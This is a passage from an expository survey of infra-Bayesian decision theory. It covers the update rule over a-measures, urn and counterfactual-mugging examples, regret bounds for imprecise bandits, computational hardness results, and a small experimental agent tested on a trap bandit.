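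However, the scales alone can mislead a worst-case reasoner. Without constants, no act could be worth more than 0.01 under the distribution that gave E a probability of 0.01, so that distribution would nearly always determine the choice. This is right if the excluded states would have paid 0. If they would have paid 1, the second step adds a constant of 0.99 under that distribution and 0.5 under the one that gave E a probability of 0.5. Acts are then worth between 0.99 and 1 under the first distribution and between 0.5 and 1 under the second, so the second nearly always determines the choice.

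To see that the update preserves the original ranking, write (f, g) for the act that pays f in E and g outside it. After the first two steps, an a-measure gives f the value

λ Σ_{ω in E} p(ω) f(ω) + [c + λ Σ_{ω not in E} p(ω) g(ω)].

This is exactly the value that the same a-measure originally gave to (f, g). Since that is true of every a-measure in the set, the lowest value of f after the first two steps is V(f, g). The third step turns this into

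V_E(f) = [V(f, g) − V(0, g)] / [V(1, g) − V(0, g)].

The agent subtracts the same number for every f and divides by the same positive number, so the ranking cannot change. It therefore prefers f to f′ after learning E exactly when it preferred (f, g) to (f′, g) before. If its plan was the best available, no other way of continuing after E can look better.

When the agent has a single distribution, the payoffs outside E add the same amount to every term, so they cancel and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. With several a-measures they do not cancel, because the worst a-measure may differ from act to act.

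The division fails if V(1, g) = V(0, g), which means that nothing the agent receives in E can affect its worst case. Unlike Bayes' rule, which fails only for events of probability 0, this update can fail for an event that is likely under most of the distributions. Suppose an agent thinks an urn may contain any number of blue balls, including none, and will be paid only if a ball drawn from it is blue. Its worst case is 0 however large the payment, so it cannot update on the news that the ball is blue.

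### The urn after "not green"

The urn's credal set runs from the composition with 15 blue balls to the one with 45, and everything in between is a mixture of the two. Each endpoint is an a-measure with scale 1 and constant 0. The first two steps of the update turn the endpoints into the following:

| Blue balls | Mass on red | Mass on blue | Constant if green pays 1 | Constant if green pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
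| 15 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 45 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

If green would have paid 1, a bet on blue is worth 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 with 15 blue balls and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 with 45. The second term in each sum is the constant, which replaces the hedge that the payoff on green provided before green was ruled out. A bet on red is worth 5/6 with 15 blue balls but only 1/2 with 45.

| What the agent holds after "not green" | Green pays 1: before rescaling | Green pays 1: after | Green pays 0: before rescaling | Green pays 0: after |
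|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bet on blue | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0 on both colours | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on both colours | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent bets on blue if green would have paid 1 and on red if green would have paid 0, as it planned in each case. The final values match those of the Dempster–Shafer rule in the first case and the naive Bayes rule in the second.

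In both cases, one of the two a-measures is redundant. When green pays 1, rescaling gives the 45-ball urn masses of 2/5 and 3/5 and a constant of 0, and the 15-ball urn masses of 2/5 and 1/5 and a constant of 2/5. The 15-ball urn could give an act a lower value only if the act paid more than 1 on blue, which no act does. The agent can therefore drop that urn and is left with an ordinary probability distribution. When green pays 0, the agent can drop the 45-ball urn instead.

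The constants do more work when green pays something in between. If green would have paid 0.4, an act that pays x on red and y on blue has these values after rescaling:

- (10x + 5y + 4)/19 with 15 blue balls;
- (10x + 15y)/19 with 45 blue balls.

The 15-ball urn gives the lower value when the act pays more than 0.4 on blue, and the 45-ball urn does when it pays less. A bet of 1 is worth 10/19 on red and 9/19 on blue, while a bet of 0.4 is worth 4/19 on red and 6/19 on blue. The agent therefore prefers red for the larger bet and blue for the smaller one, which is the reversal found earlier. No Choquet agent would show this reversal, but two a-measures with different constants can represent it.

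Kosoy acknowledges that the update appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 work, which describes beliefs as rankings of acts and has no a-measures. The difference is that an infra-Bayesian agent uses its plan to determine the payoff on the excluded event. Kosoy claims that the main new contribution is the connection to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards.

The new form does have a practical advantage, because the agent has less to remember. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent also keeps to its plan, but it must remember its original credal set and the options it turned down. An infra-Bayesian agent can forget both, because the constants contain all it needs to know about the branches its observations have ruled out. Updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating once on both, provided the agent uses the same plan throughout.

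### Updating a prior over hypotheses

When the agent has mixed several hypotheses by weight, it can update each one separately and then adjust the weights. The weight of hypothesis i is multiplied by

V_i(1, g) − V_i(0, g),

and the agent then scales the weights so that they sum to 1. This follows from the formula for V_E, since the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values under its parts. For a hypothesis with a single distribution, the factor is just the probability of E, as in Bayes' rule. In general, it measures how much the agent's payoff in E can change its worst case under that hypothesis.

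This makes the weights depend on the stakes. Suppose the two urn hypotheses, one with 15 to 45 blue balls and one with exactly 30, each have weight 1/2. If green would have paid 1, the factors after "not green" are 5/6 for the wide hypothesis and 2/3 for the exact one, and the wide hypothesis's weight rises to 5/9. If green would have paid 0, the same report gives factors of 1/2 and 2/3, and the wide hypothesis's weight falls to 3/7. The weights therefore guide the agent's actions and don't measure its confidence that a hypothesis is true.

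A hypothesis whose factor is 0 drops out of the mixture. This loses no guidance about what to choose, because under that hypothesis the agent's further choices make no difference to the worst case.

### What the agent must know about the excluded branches

Unlike a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent needs its utility function to update its beliefs. It also needs to know what it would have done on branches that did not occur. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which much depends on these two inputs.

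An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible environments, it receives 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, it receives 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates prior by prior is indifferent, because the worst payoff for either answer is 0. The infra-Bayesian values, before rescaling, depend on what the agent would have said after tails.

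| Planned answer after tails | Constant, first environment | Constant, second environment | Value of "heads" now | Value of "tails" now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, and an agent with that plan keeps to it. An agent that had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails should also say "heads" now. An agent that is wrong about what it would have done may therefore choose wrongly on the branch it is on.

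The requirement adds little work for an agent that makes its own plans, because it already had to work out those payoffs to plan. It is a greater burden when several agents want to pool what they know, or when a designer changes an agent's goals. An updated infradistribution already includes the old goals in its constants, so the agent would have to return to its original set and start again. Kosoy has also played down the rule's importance, doubting that the theory needed a neat update and suggesting that good learning algorithms matter more in practice.

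Updating also raises the question of what the resulting set means. A credal set represents the claim that the true distribution is one of its members. One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work asked what fact about the world could make a set of a-measures correct, since it seemed to describe the agent's behaviour rather than its surroundings. Kosoy answers that both can be read as guarantees. With a credal set, the agent is guaranteed a certain expected payoff if the true distribution is in the set, and nothing otherwise. With a more general infradistribution, the guaranteed amount varies with the true distribution, much as a fuzzy property can hold to a greater or lesser degree. This reading gives the set a meaning, but that meaning still depends on the agent's payoffs.

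### Deferring to an earlier judgement

The proof shows that the agent will agree with its earlier self, but not that the earlier self was right. Another reader raised this objection about the coin example, asking why an agent that is indifferent between the two answers once the coin shows heads should defer to an earlier self that wasn't indifferent.

Kosoy replies that the same question applies to any Bayesian. A prior is subjective, so an agent doesn't have to derive today's beliefs from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. The rule describes what happens if the past self can enforce its opinions, and infra-Bayesian updating does the same for sets of probabilities. Kosoy adds that standard guarantees for learning algorithms measure performance from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm meant to meet them should keep to that standpoint.

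The comparison with Bayes' rule is only partly convincing. The infra-Bayesian agent has to bet on one colour rather than another because of what green would have paid, so the objection from consequentialism applies to it in full. A Bayesian who follows the earlier plan never has to do this, and so loses nothing by being consistent. The point about guarantees is stronger, at least for someone designing an agent to act in an unknown environment. The designer chooses a whole policy before any observation and wants the one with the best guarantee, and so has good reason not to want the agent to reconsider.

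The disagreement is sharpest in the counterfactual mugging problem, which Kosoy describes to Filan. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. After heads, paying seems only to lose $100.

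An infra-Bayesian agent considers two world models, one where the predictor expects it to pay and one where the predictor expects it to refuse. It assigns infinite utility to a false prediction, so the worst case is always one where the prediction comes true. After heads, the first model has a constant of 500,000 and the second a constant of 0. Paying is still worth 499,950 and refusing 0, so the agent pays. Kosoy counts this as a success because agents with this policy end up richer on average. Anyone who thinks it foolish to hand over $100 for a prize they can no longer win will count it against the rule.

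Kosoy does allow that the earlier self should sometimes give way. An agent may have reason to expect that it will reason better later, for example because it will have had time to run more computations. Its beliefs about the outside world can then change in ways that the update does not permit. The usual rule applies again if the agent treats the results of those computations as observations. This works only for discoveries that the agent could provide for in advance. It helps less when an agent finds its whole way of describing the world inadequate. That case worried a third reader, who suspected that full dynamic consistency is too strict for agents with limited reasoning ability.

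### Whether worst-case reasoning is paranoid

A person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but sensible people do not plan around that worst case. An agent that assumed the worst about everything it did not understand might treat a puzzling physics experiment as the work of an enemy.

Kosoy's answer has two parts. First, the agent compares expected payoffs under each distribution, not the worst possible outcomes, so a small chance of disaster gets only a small weight. Second, the agent reasons from the worst case only within each hypothesis, and it averages across hypotheses by their weight in the prior. One hypothesis may put a low upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about matters that none of its hypotheses constrains.

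Hypotheses under which every plan has a disastrous worst case also tend to cancel out when an agent compares plans. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.95 to the hypothesis that life will go on as usual and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including a meteor strike. If every plan's worst-case value is 0 under the second hypothesis, that hypothesis does not affect how the agent ranks its plans.

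The result is similar if the meteor hypothesis slightly favours one plan. Suppose a day's work is worth 0.8 in ordinary life and 0 if the worst happens, while a day of farewell calls is worth 0.5 and 0.01. If the agent mixes the two hypotheses by weight, work is worth 0.76 and the calls about 0.48, so it works. If it took the union of the hypotheses instead, work would be worth 0 and the calls 0.01, so it would make the calls.

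The reply therefore protects an agent only if it mixes where it should. Aryal and colleagues measured the regret from failing to do so in simulations where the higher-reward option of two sometimes carried a risk of catastrophe. Their infra-Bayesian agent treated "safe" and "risky" as a union. When only 1 per cent of the simulated worlds were risky, its median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent that knew this percentage. If the infra-Bayesian agent had put the same weights on the two possibilities, it would have been identical to the Bayesian one.

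But an agent with a credal set was supposed to be unable to supply such weights. Kosoy's response is that the hypotheses are broad claims about the environment instead of complete descriptions of it. The agent cannot formulate the exact truth, but it can probably formulate some informative claim that is true. Several such claims can be true at once, so the weights need not be probabilities that each claim is the only correct one. One can also read them as setting how much the agent cares about doing well under each claim, with less weight on complicated ones. This makes the weights easier to accept than a probability for every composition of the urn, but they still affect what the agent does, and the theory does not determine them.

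Kosoy defends worst-case reasoning on the grounds that it provides a long-run guarantee. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis the agent can learn, a patient agent will in the long run obtain at least the expected payoff guaranteed under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning provides no comparable guarantee.

Minimax regret would be a less pessimistic alternative, and Kosoy points out that the theory can already express it if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. If each distribution p in a credal set has a scale of 1 and a constant equal to 1 minus the best expected payoff available under p, then the value of an act under p is 1 minus its regret, and the act with the highest worst-case value is the one with the smallest maximum regret. The constants depend on the menu, so, as usual with minimax regret, options the agent will never take can affect its choice.

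## Learning when the hypotheses are themselves sets

Kosoy defended worst-case reasoning by pointing to its long-run guarantee. Learning theorists make such guarantees precise by bounding regret, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn. Most results for hypotheses that are credal sets concern bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same options, called arms, and has no changing state to track.

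### Regret against a guarantee

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) describes the problem as a game against nature. Each hypothesis h assigns every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis, h\*, is true, but the agent does not know which. Each of the T rounds goes as follows.

1. The agent picks an arm x.
2. Nature picks any distribution in h\*(x). Its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
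3. The agent sees an outcome y from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

The agent may learn which sets nature has to choose from, but not which member nature will choose next. Kosoy therefore compares it with an agent that knows h\* and nothing more. In each round, that agent can guarantee an expected reward of

V\* = max min E_P[r(x, y)], over all arms x and then over all P in h\*(x).

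The regret is T × V\* minus the learner's expected total reward, when nature plays as badly for the learner as h\* allows.

Ordinary regret is more demanding, because it compares the agent with either the best arm for the distribution that generates the outcomes or the best single arm in hindsight. Aryal and colleagues give an example in which the two notions differ. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and nature chooses both probabilities again in each round. The second arm has the better guarantee, so V\* is 0.4. If nature always chooses 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, an agent that always takes the second arm has no regret against the guarantee, but has an ordinary regret of 0.3 per round. Aryal and colleagues think the agent should stay with the second arm however often the first one gives a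 reward, since an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive.

That seems too complacent, but the agent may have other hypotheses that are also true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis earns at least about as much as the best guarantee any true hypothesis gives. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with probability at least 0.6. Nature's behaviour in the example also fits this hypothesis, so the learner must now earn about 0.6 per round. So how well it does in a friendly environment depends on whether one of its hypotheses describes the friendliness.

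Kosoy gives up the comparison with hindsight partly because it is not well defined here, since nature chooses an outcome only for the arm the agent took. Low regret against hindsight can also be unattainable when each round consists of several steps. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) recovers lower bounds of this kind from a general measure of how hard a problem is to learn.

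Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that when there are few arms, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve regret of order √T, because the best arm in hindsight earns at least as much as the guarantee. Learning is difficult when there are infinitely many arms and the agent can try only a few of them.

### Imprecise bandits

One of Kosoy's examples is an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach on one road or to the cinema on another, and both roads cross a third. The expected total of beach and cinema trips and the expected traffic on the third road are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema trips varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting.

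The algorithm can learn the two constants but not how trips will divide on a given day. It gets the best guarantee by giving the beach and cinema roads the same settings. If drivers waited longer on one road, in the worst case all the residents would take it, so the algorithm could give the crossing traffic at the other junction more green time without lowering the guarantee. The two constants then determine how to divide green time between the residents and the crossing traffic.

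Kosoy's result covers hypotheses that meet the following conditions:

- A hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome, not the rest of the distribution.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.8 in expectation".
- The equations are also linear in the unknown parameters.
- For each arm, the reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes only gradually with it.

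The agent's reward need not vary smoothly from arm to arm, because nature may respond to a tiny change in the lights with a completely different division of trips. The first condition is also less strict than it looks. For example, a hypothesis can restrict a quantity's variance if the recorded outcome includes its square.

The restriction to equations is more serious. "This arm's average reward is at least 0.4" is an inequality, and Kosoy reports that hypotheses of this form often lead to poor regret bounds. If the agent observes only its reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward or does not constrain it at all. The agent therefore usually needs to observe more than the reward, as the traffic algorithm does when it counts the trips on each road.

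Feedback matters in prediction problems too. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study hypotheses that allow several correct labels for the same case. In one of their problems, with a single case and three labels, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the learner never finds out whether its answers were mistakes. If it sees the whole set of correct labels each round, its total regret is at most log₂ 3, about 1.6.

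Kosoy's algorithm keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that still fit the data, and works in cycles.

1. It starts with every hypothesis in the confidence set.
2. It finds the hypothesis in the set with the highest guaranteed value, and picks the arm that achieves this value.
3. It plays that arm repeatedly and keeps track of the average outcome, until the average is precise enough to shrink the confidence set substantially in some direction.
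4. It removes the hypotheses that fit the average too poorly, and returns to step 2.

The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. The true hypothesis very probably stays in the confidence set, so the algorithm aims for a value of at least V\*. If the average outcome fits the optimistic hypothesis, the agent has earned about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, even if the hypothesis is false. If the average outcome does not fit, the agent loses reward for a while but can then discard a fixed share of the confidence set. This can happen only a limited number of times before the remaining hypotheses are too similar for their differences to matter.

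Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after T rounds is at most of order

(R/σ) d² k^(5/6) √T + d²C.

d is the dimension of the space containing the hypotheses, k is the number of equations, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards 0 like 1/√T, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of arms. In the special case of ordinary linear bandits, the bound is of order d²√T, whereas the best possible bound is of order d√T.

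The parameters R and σ have no counterpart in the ordinary theory. R acts like a condition number, which measures how far small errors in the data can distort the solution of a system of equations. σ is a generalised sine of the angle at which the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. Suppose the possible expected outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis restricts them to a line. If the line passes 0.995 from the centre, it is nearly tangent to the edge, and σ is about 0.1. Moving it 0.015 towards the centre doubles its length inside the disc, from 0.2 to 0.4, so a small error in the equation can greatly change the set of outcomes the hypothesis allows. The same error in a line through the centre would barely change that length. Kosoy's earlier thesis gives examples showing that no bound of this general kind can leave out either R or σ.

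The bound describes how learning speeds up over time better than it describes how long learning takes. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month. The patient has three symptoms, one of which follows no known pattern, and the doctor must learn five numbers that govern the other two. Here σ = 1, R is at most 12, d = 10 and k = 5, so the factor in front of √T can be as large as about 4,600. With that factor, and with the omitted constant and logarithms set to 1, the bound guarantees an average regret below one unit only after about 21 million months. For comparison, the symptoms can change the reward for a given treatment by at most two units. An actual learner may do far better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

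### A general theory of regret

Appel and Kosoy extend a theory that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for agents with ordinary probabilistic models. In each round, the agent makes a decision and receives an observation. The decision may be a whole policy for an episode of several steps, and the observation may be everything that happens in that episode, so the theory covers reinforcement learning as well as bandits. In their extension, a model assigns each decision a credal set instead of a single distribution.

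The central quantity in Foster's theory is the decision-estimation coefficient. A good decision should either earn nearly as much as the best one or help the agent distinguish between its models. The coefficient measures how far a problem prevents this. Let f(a) be the expected reward of decision a under the agent's current estimate, and V_M the value that model M guarantees. For a given ε, the agent chooses probabilities p for its decisions to minimise

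max E_p[V_M − f(a)], over all models M whose average squared distance from the estimate under p is at most ε².

This is the most the agent can lose under a model that its decisions barely distinguish from its estimate. If this maximum loss shrinks quickly enough as ε shrinks, the agent can learn with little regret.

To adapt this to credal sets, Appel and Kosoy use an asymmetric distance. A model counts as close to the estimate if every distribution in the estimate is near some distribution in the model's set, because the model could then have produced the same data. The reverse need not hold, so a model that allows a wide range of behaviour is close to an estimate that predicts a small part of that range, and the agent does not need to tell them apart. Their final version also includes models slightly beyond the limit, with less weight.

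The estimates come from an algorithm that imitates a prediction market. Each model has a bettor that bets against the market's predictions when they fall outside the model's credal set. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a true model's bettor kept making money, it would eventually own more than the market's total wealth, which is impossible. The predictions can therefore stay far from a true model only for a limited time, about as long as with Bayesian updating in the ordinary case.

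Another bettor makes money when the market overestimates rewards. Without this bettor, the market's predictions could fit a true model and still mislead the agent. Suppose a true model allows any expected reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, and the arm always gives a reward of 0.8. A market that keeps predicting 0.9 is consistent with the model but overestimates the arm's reward.

Setting aside the difficulty of estimation, the coefficient determines whether an agent can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T to some power below 1. The exact rate is less certain. If the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4), but the lower bound is only of order √T. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives a sharper classification for a prediction problem in which both the hypotheses and the learner's answers may contain several labels. Up to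 logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, of order √N, or of order N.

Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to two cases. The first is the linear bandits of Kosoy's earlier paper, with finite but possibly very large sets of arms and outcomes. The new bound is of order d(1/σ + 1)R√(kT), so it grows with d instead of d². In the doctor's example, this reduces the 21 million months to about 290,000.

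The second case is a robust Markov decision process with rectangular transition sets, which the agent must learn instead of knowing them in advance. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy show that regret after T episodes need be no more than about

H√(S³AT).

The best earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, grows like T^(2/3), so the new one is better in the long run. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes better after about S⁷A episodes, which is 50 million for 10 states and 5 actions.

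Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm. In each round, the agent must solve an optimisation problem over all its models and all its decisions, which may be whole policies. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √T for robust decision processes. They mention one that does so if the agent can observe its opponent's actions, but when the opponent only represents the agent's own ignorance, there are no such actions to observe.

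### Which cases a computer can handle

Kosoy and Pathak give the first efficient algorithm for a class of these bandits that includes ordinary linear bandits. The arms and the possible outcomes must each form a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, and the reward must be linear in both. The algorithm then runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

It doesn't keep a list of hypotheses. Instead, it keeps a record of the average outcomes it has seen from different arms, and values each arm at

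U(x) = min [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)], over all possible outcomes y,

where p(x, y) is large if the outcome is unlike anything in the record, and λ is about √T. The formula looks like variational preferences, with a penalty for each outcome instead of each distribution. Here, the penalty makes the agent bolder, since it discounts bad outcomes that nature has not yet produced. The agent plays the arm with the highest value until the average outcome differs too much from the record, then updates the record and chooses again. If nature never uses some of the outcomes open to it, the agent never learns that they were possible, but it loses nothing by this.

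Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard. The arms can form a cube instead of a ball, the equations can depend on the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome in a slightly more complicated way, or the outcomes can form a simplex, the shape that represents all probability distributions over a finite list of results. The simplex case matters most, because a finite list of results is the usual way to describe an urn or a patient's symptoms. With only two results the simplex is a line segment, which counts as a ball, but with three it is a triangle.

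In these cases, finding the arm with the best guarantee is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for the simplex by translating into a choice of arm the hard problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They also describe a problem in which an agent that knows the hypothesis can easily find the best arm, but learning is still hard.

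### An implementation and its tests

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the a-measures that can determine an act's worst case, much as a polygon can be stored as a list of its corners. Updating creates no new corners, so the list does not grow. With a single a-measure, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four test environments.

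The main experiment, the trap bandit, produced the earlier figures on how much worse an agent does by using a union instead of a mixture. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. A safe world has only these rewards, while a risky world adds a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull of the 0.7 arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms but treats "safe" and "risky" as a union. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to "risky". Some of them choose greedily, and others use Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior.

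| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
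| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

These figures measure ordinary regret against the best policy for the true world. They imply that the trap has a 1 per cent chance of going off on each pull and that each run lasts 100 rounds. One pull of the trapped arm then adds an expected 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.4 = 9.6 to regret, so the median infra-Bayesian run in mostly risky worlds contains one such pull. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

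The infra-Bayesian agent behaves much the same in safe and risky worlds. It identifies the arm with the lower reward and stays with it. That arm behaves identically in both, so the agent never gets evidence that the world is safe.

The comparison in mostly risky worlds depends heavily on the Bayesian agent's prior. An agent that knows which arm pays more, and gives "risky" a probability α, expects 0.7 − 10α from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the trap whenever α is above 0.04. The prior of 1 per cent leads the Bayesian agent into the trap, but an even prior would have made it as careful as the other agent. The experiment shows that a badly wrong prior can be dangerous, and that an agent without one can avoid the danger if someone has included the trap among its hypotheses.

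Aryal and colleagues chose their Bayesian agents similarly for the two arms with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. Each agent was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some preferred the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent. In another test, on Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it had a complete description of the problem, so it had nothing to learn.

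The trap bandit also doesn't test the learning that Kosoy's regret bounds describe. The agent treats the union of "safe" and "risky" as a single hypothesis that guarantees about 0.3 per round, and it meets that guarantee even in a safe world. If the two were separate hypotheses, a learner with low regret on both would have to earn nearly 0.7 per round in a safe world. It would have to try the better-paying arm often enough to find out whether that arm was trapped, and so would risk the catastrophe the infra-Bayesian agent avoids. Because a loss of 1,000 is possible, the bounds give no useful guarantee over 100 rounds.

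Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly. In a safe world, it would lose about 400 in 1,000 rounds. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses and cannot plan over several steps, though they say some work on these limits is under way. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the theory of multi-step problems, including known regret bounds, but as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a multi-step implementation or an independent test of the agent.
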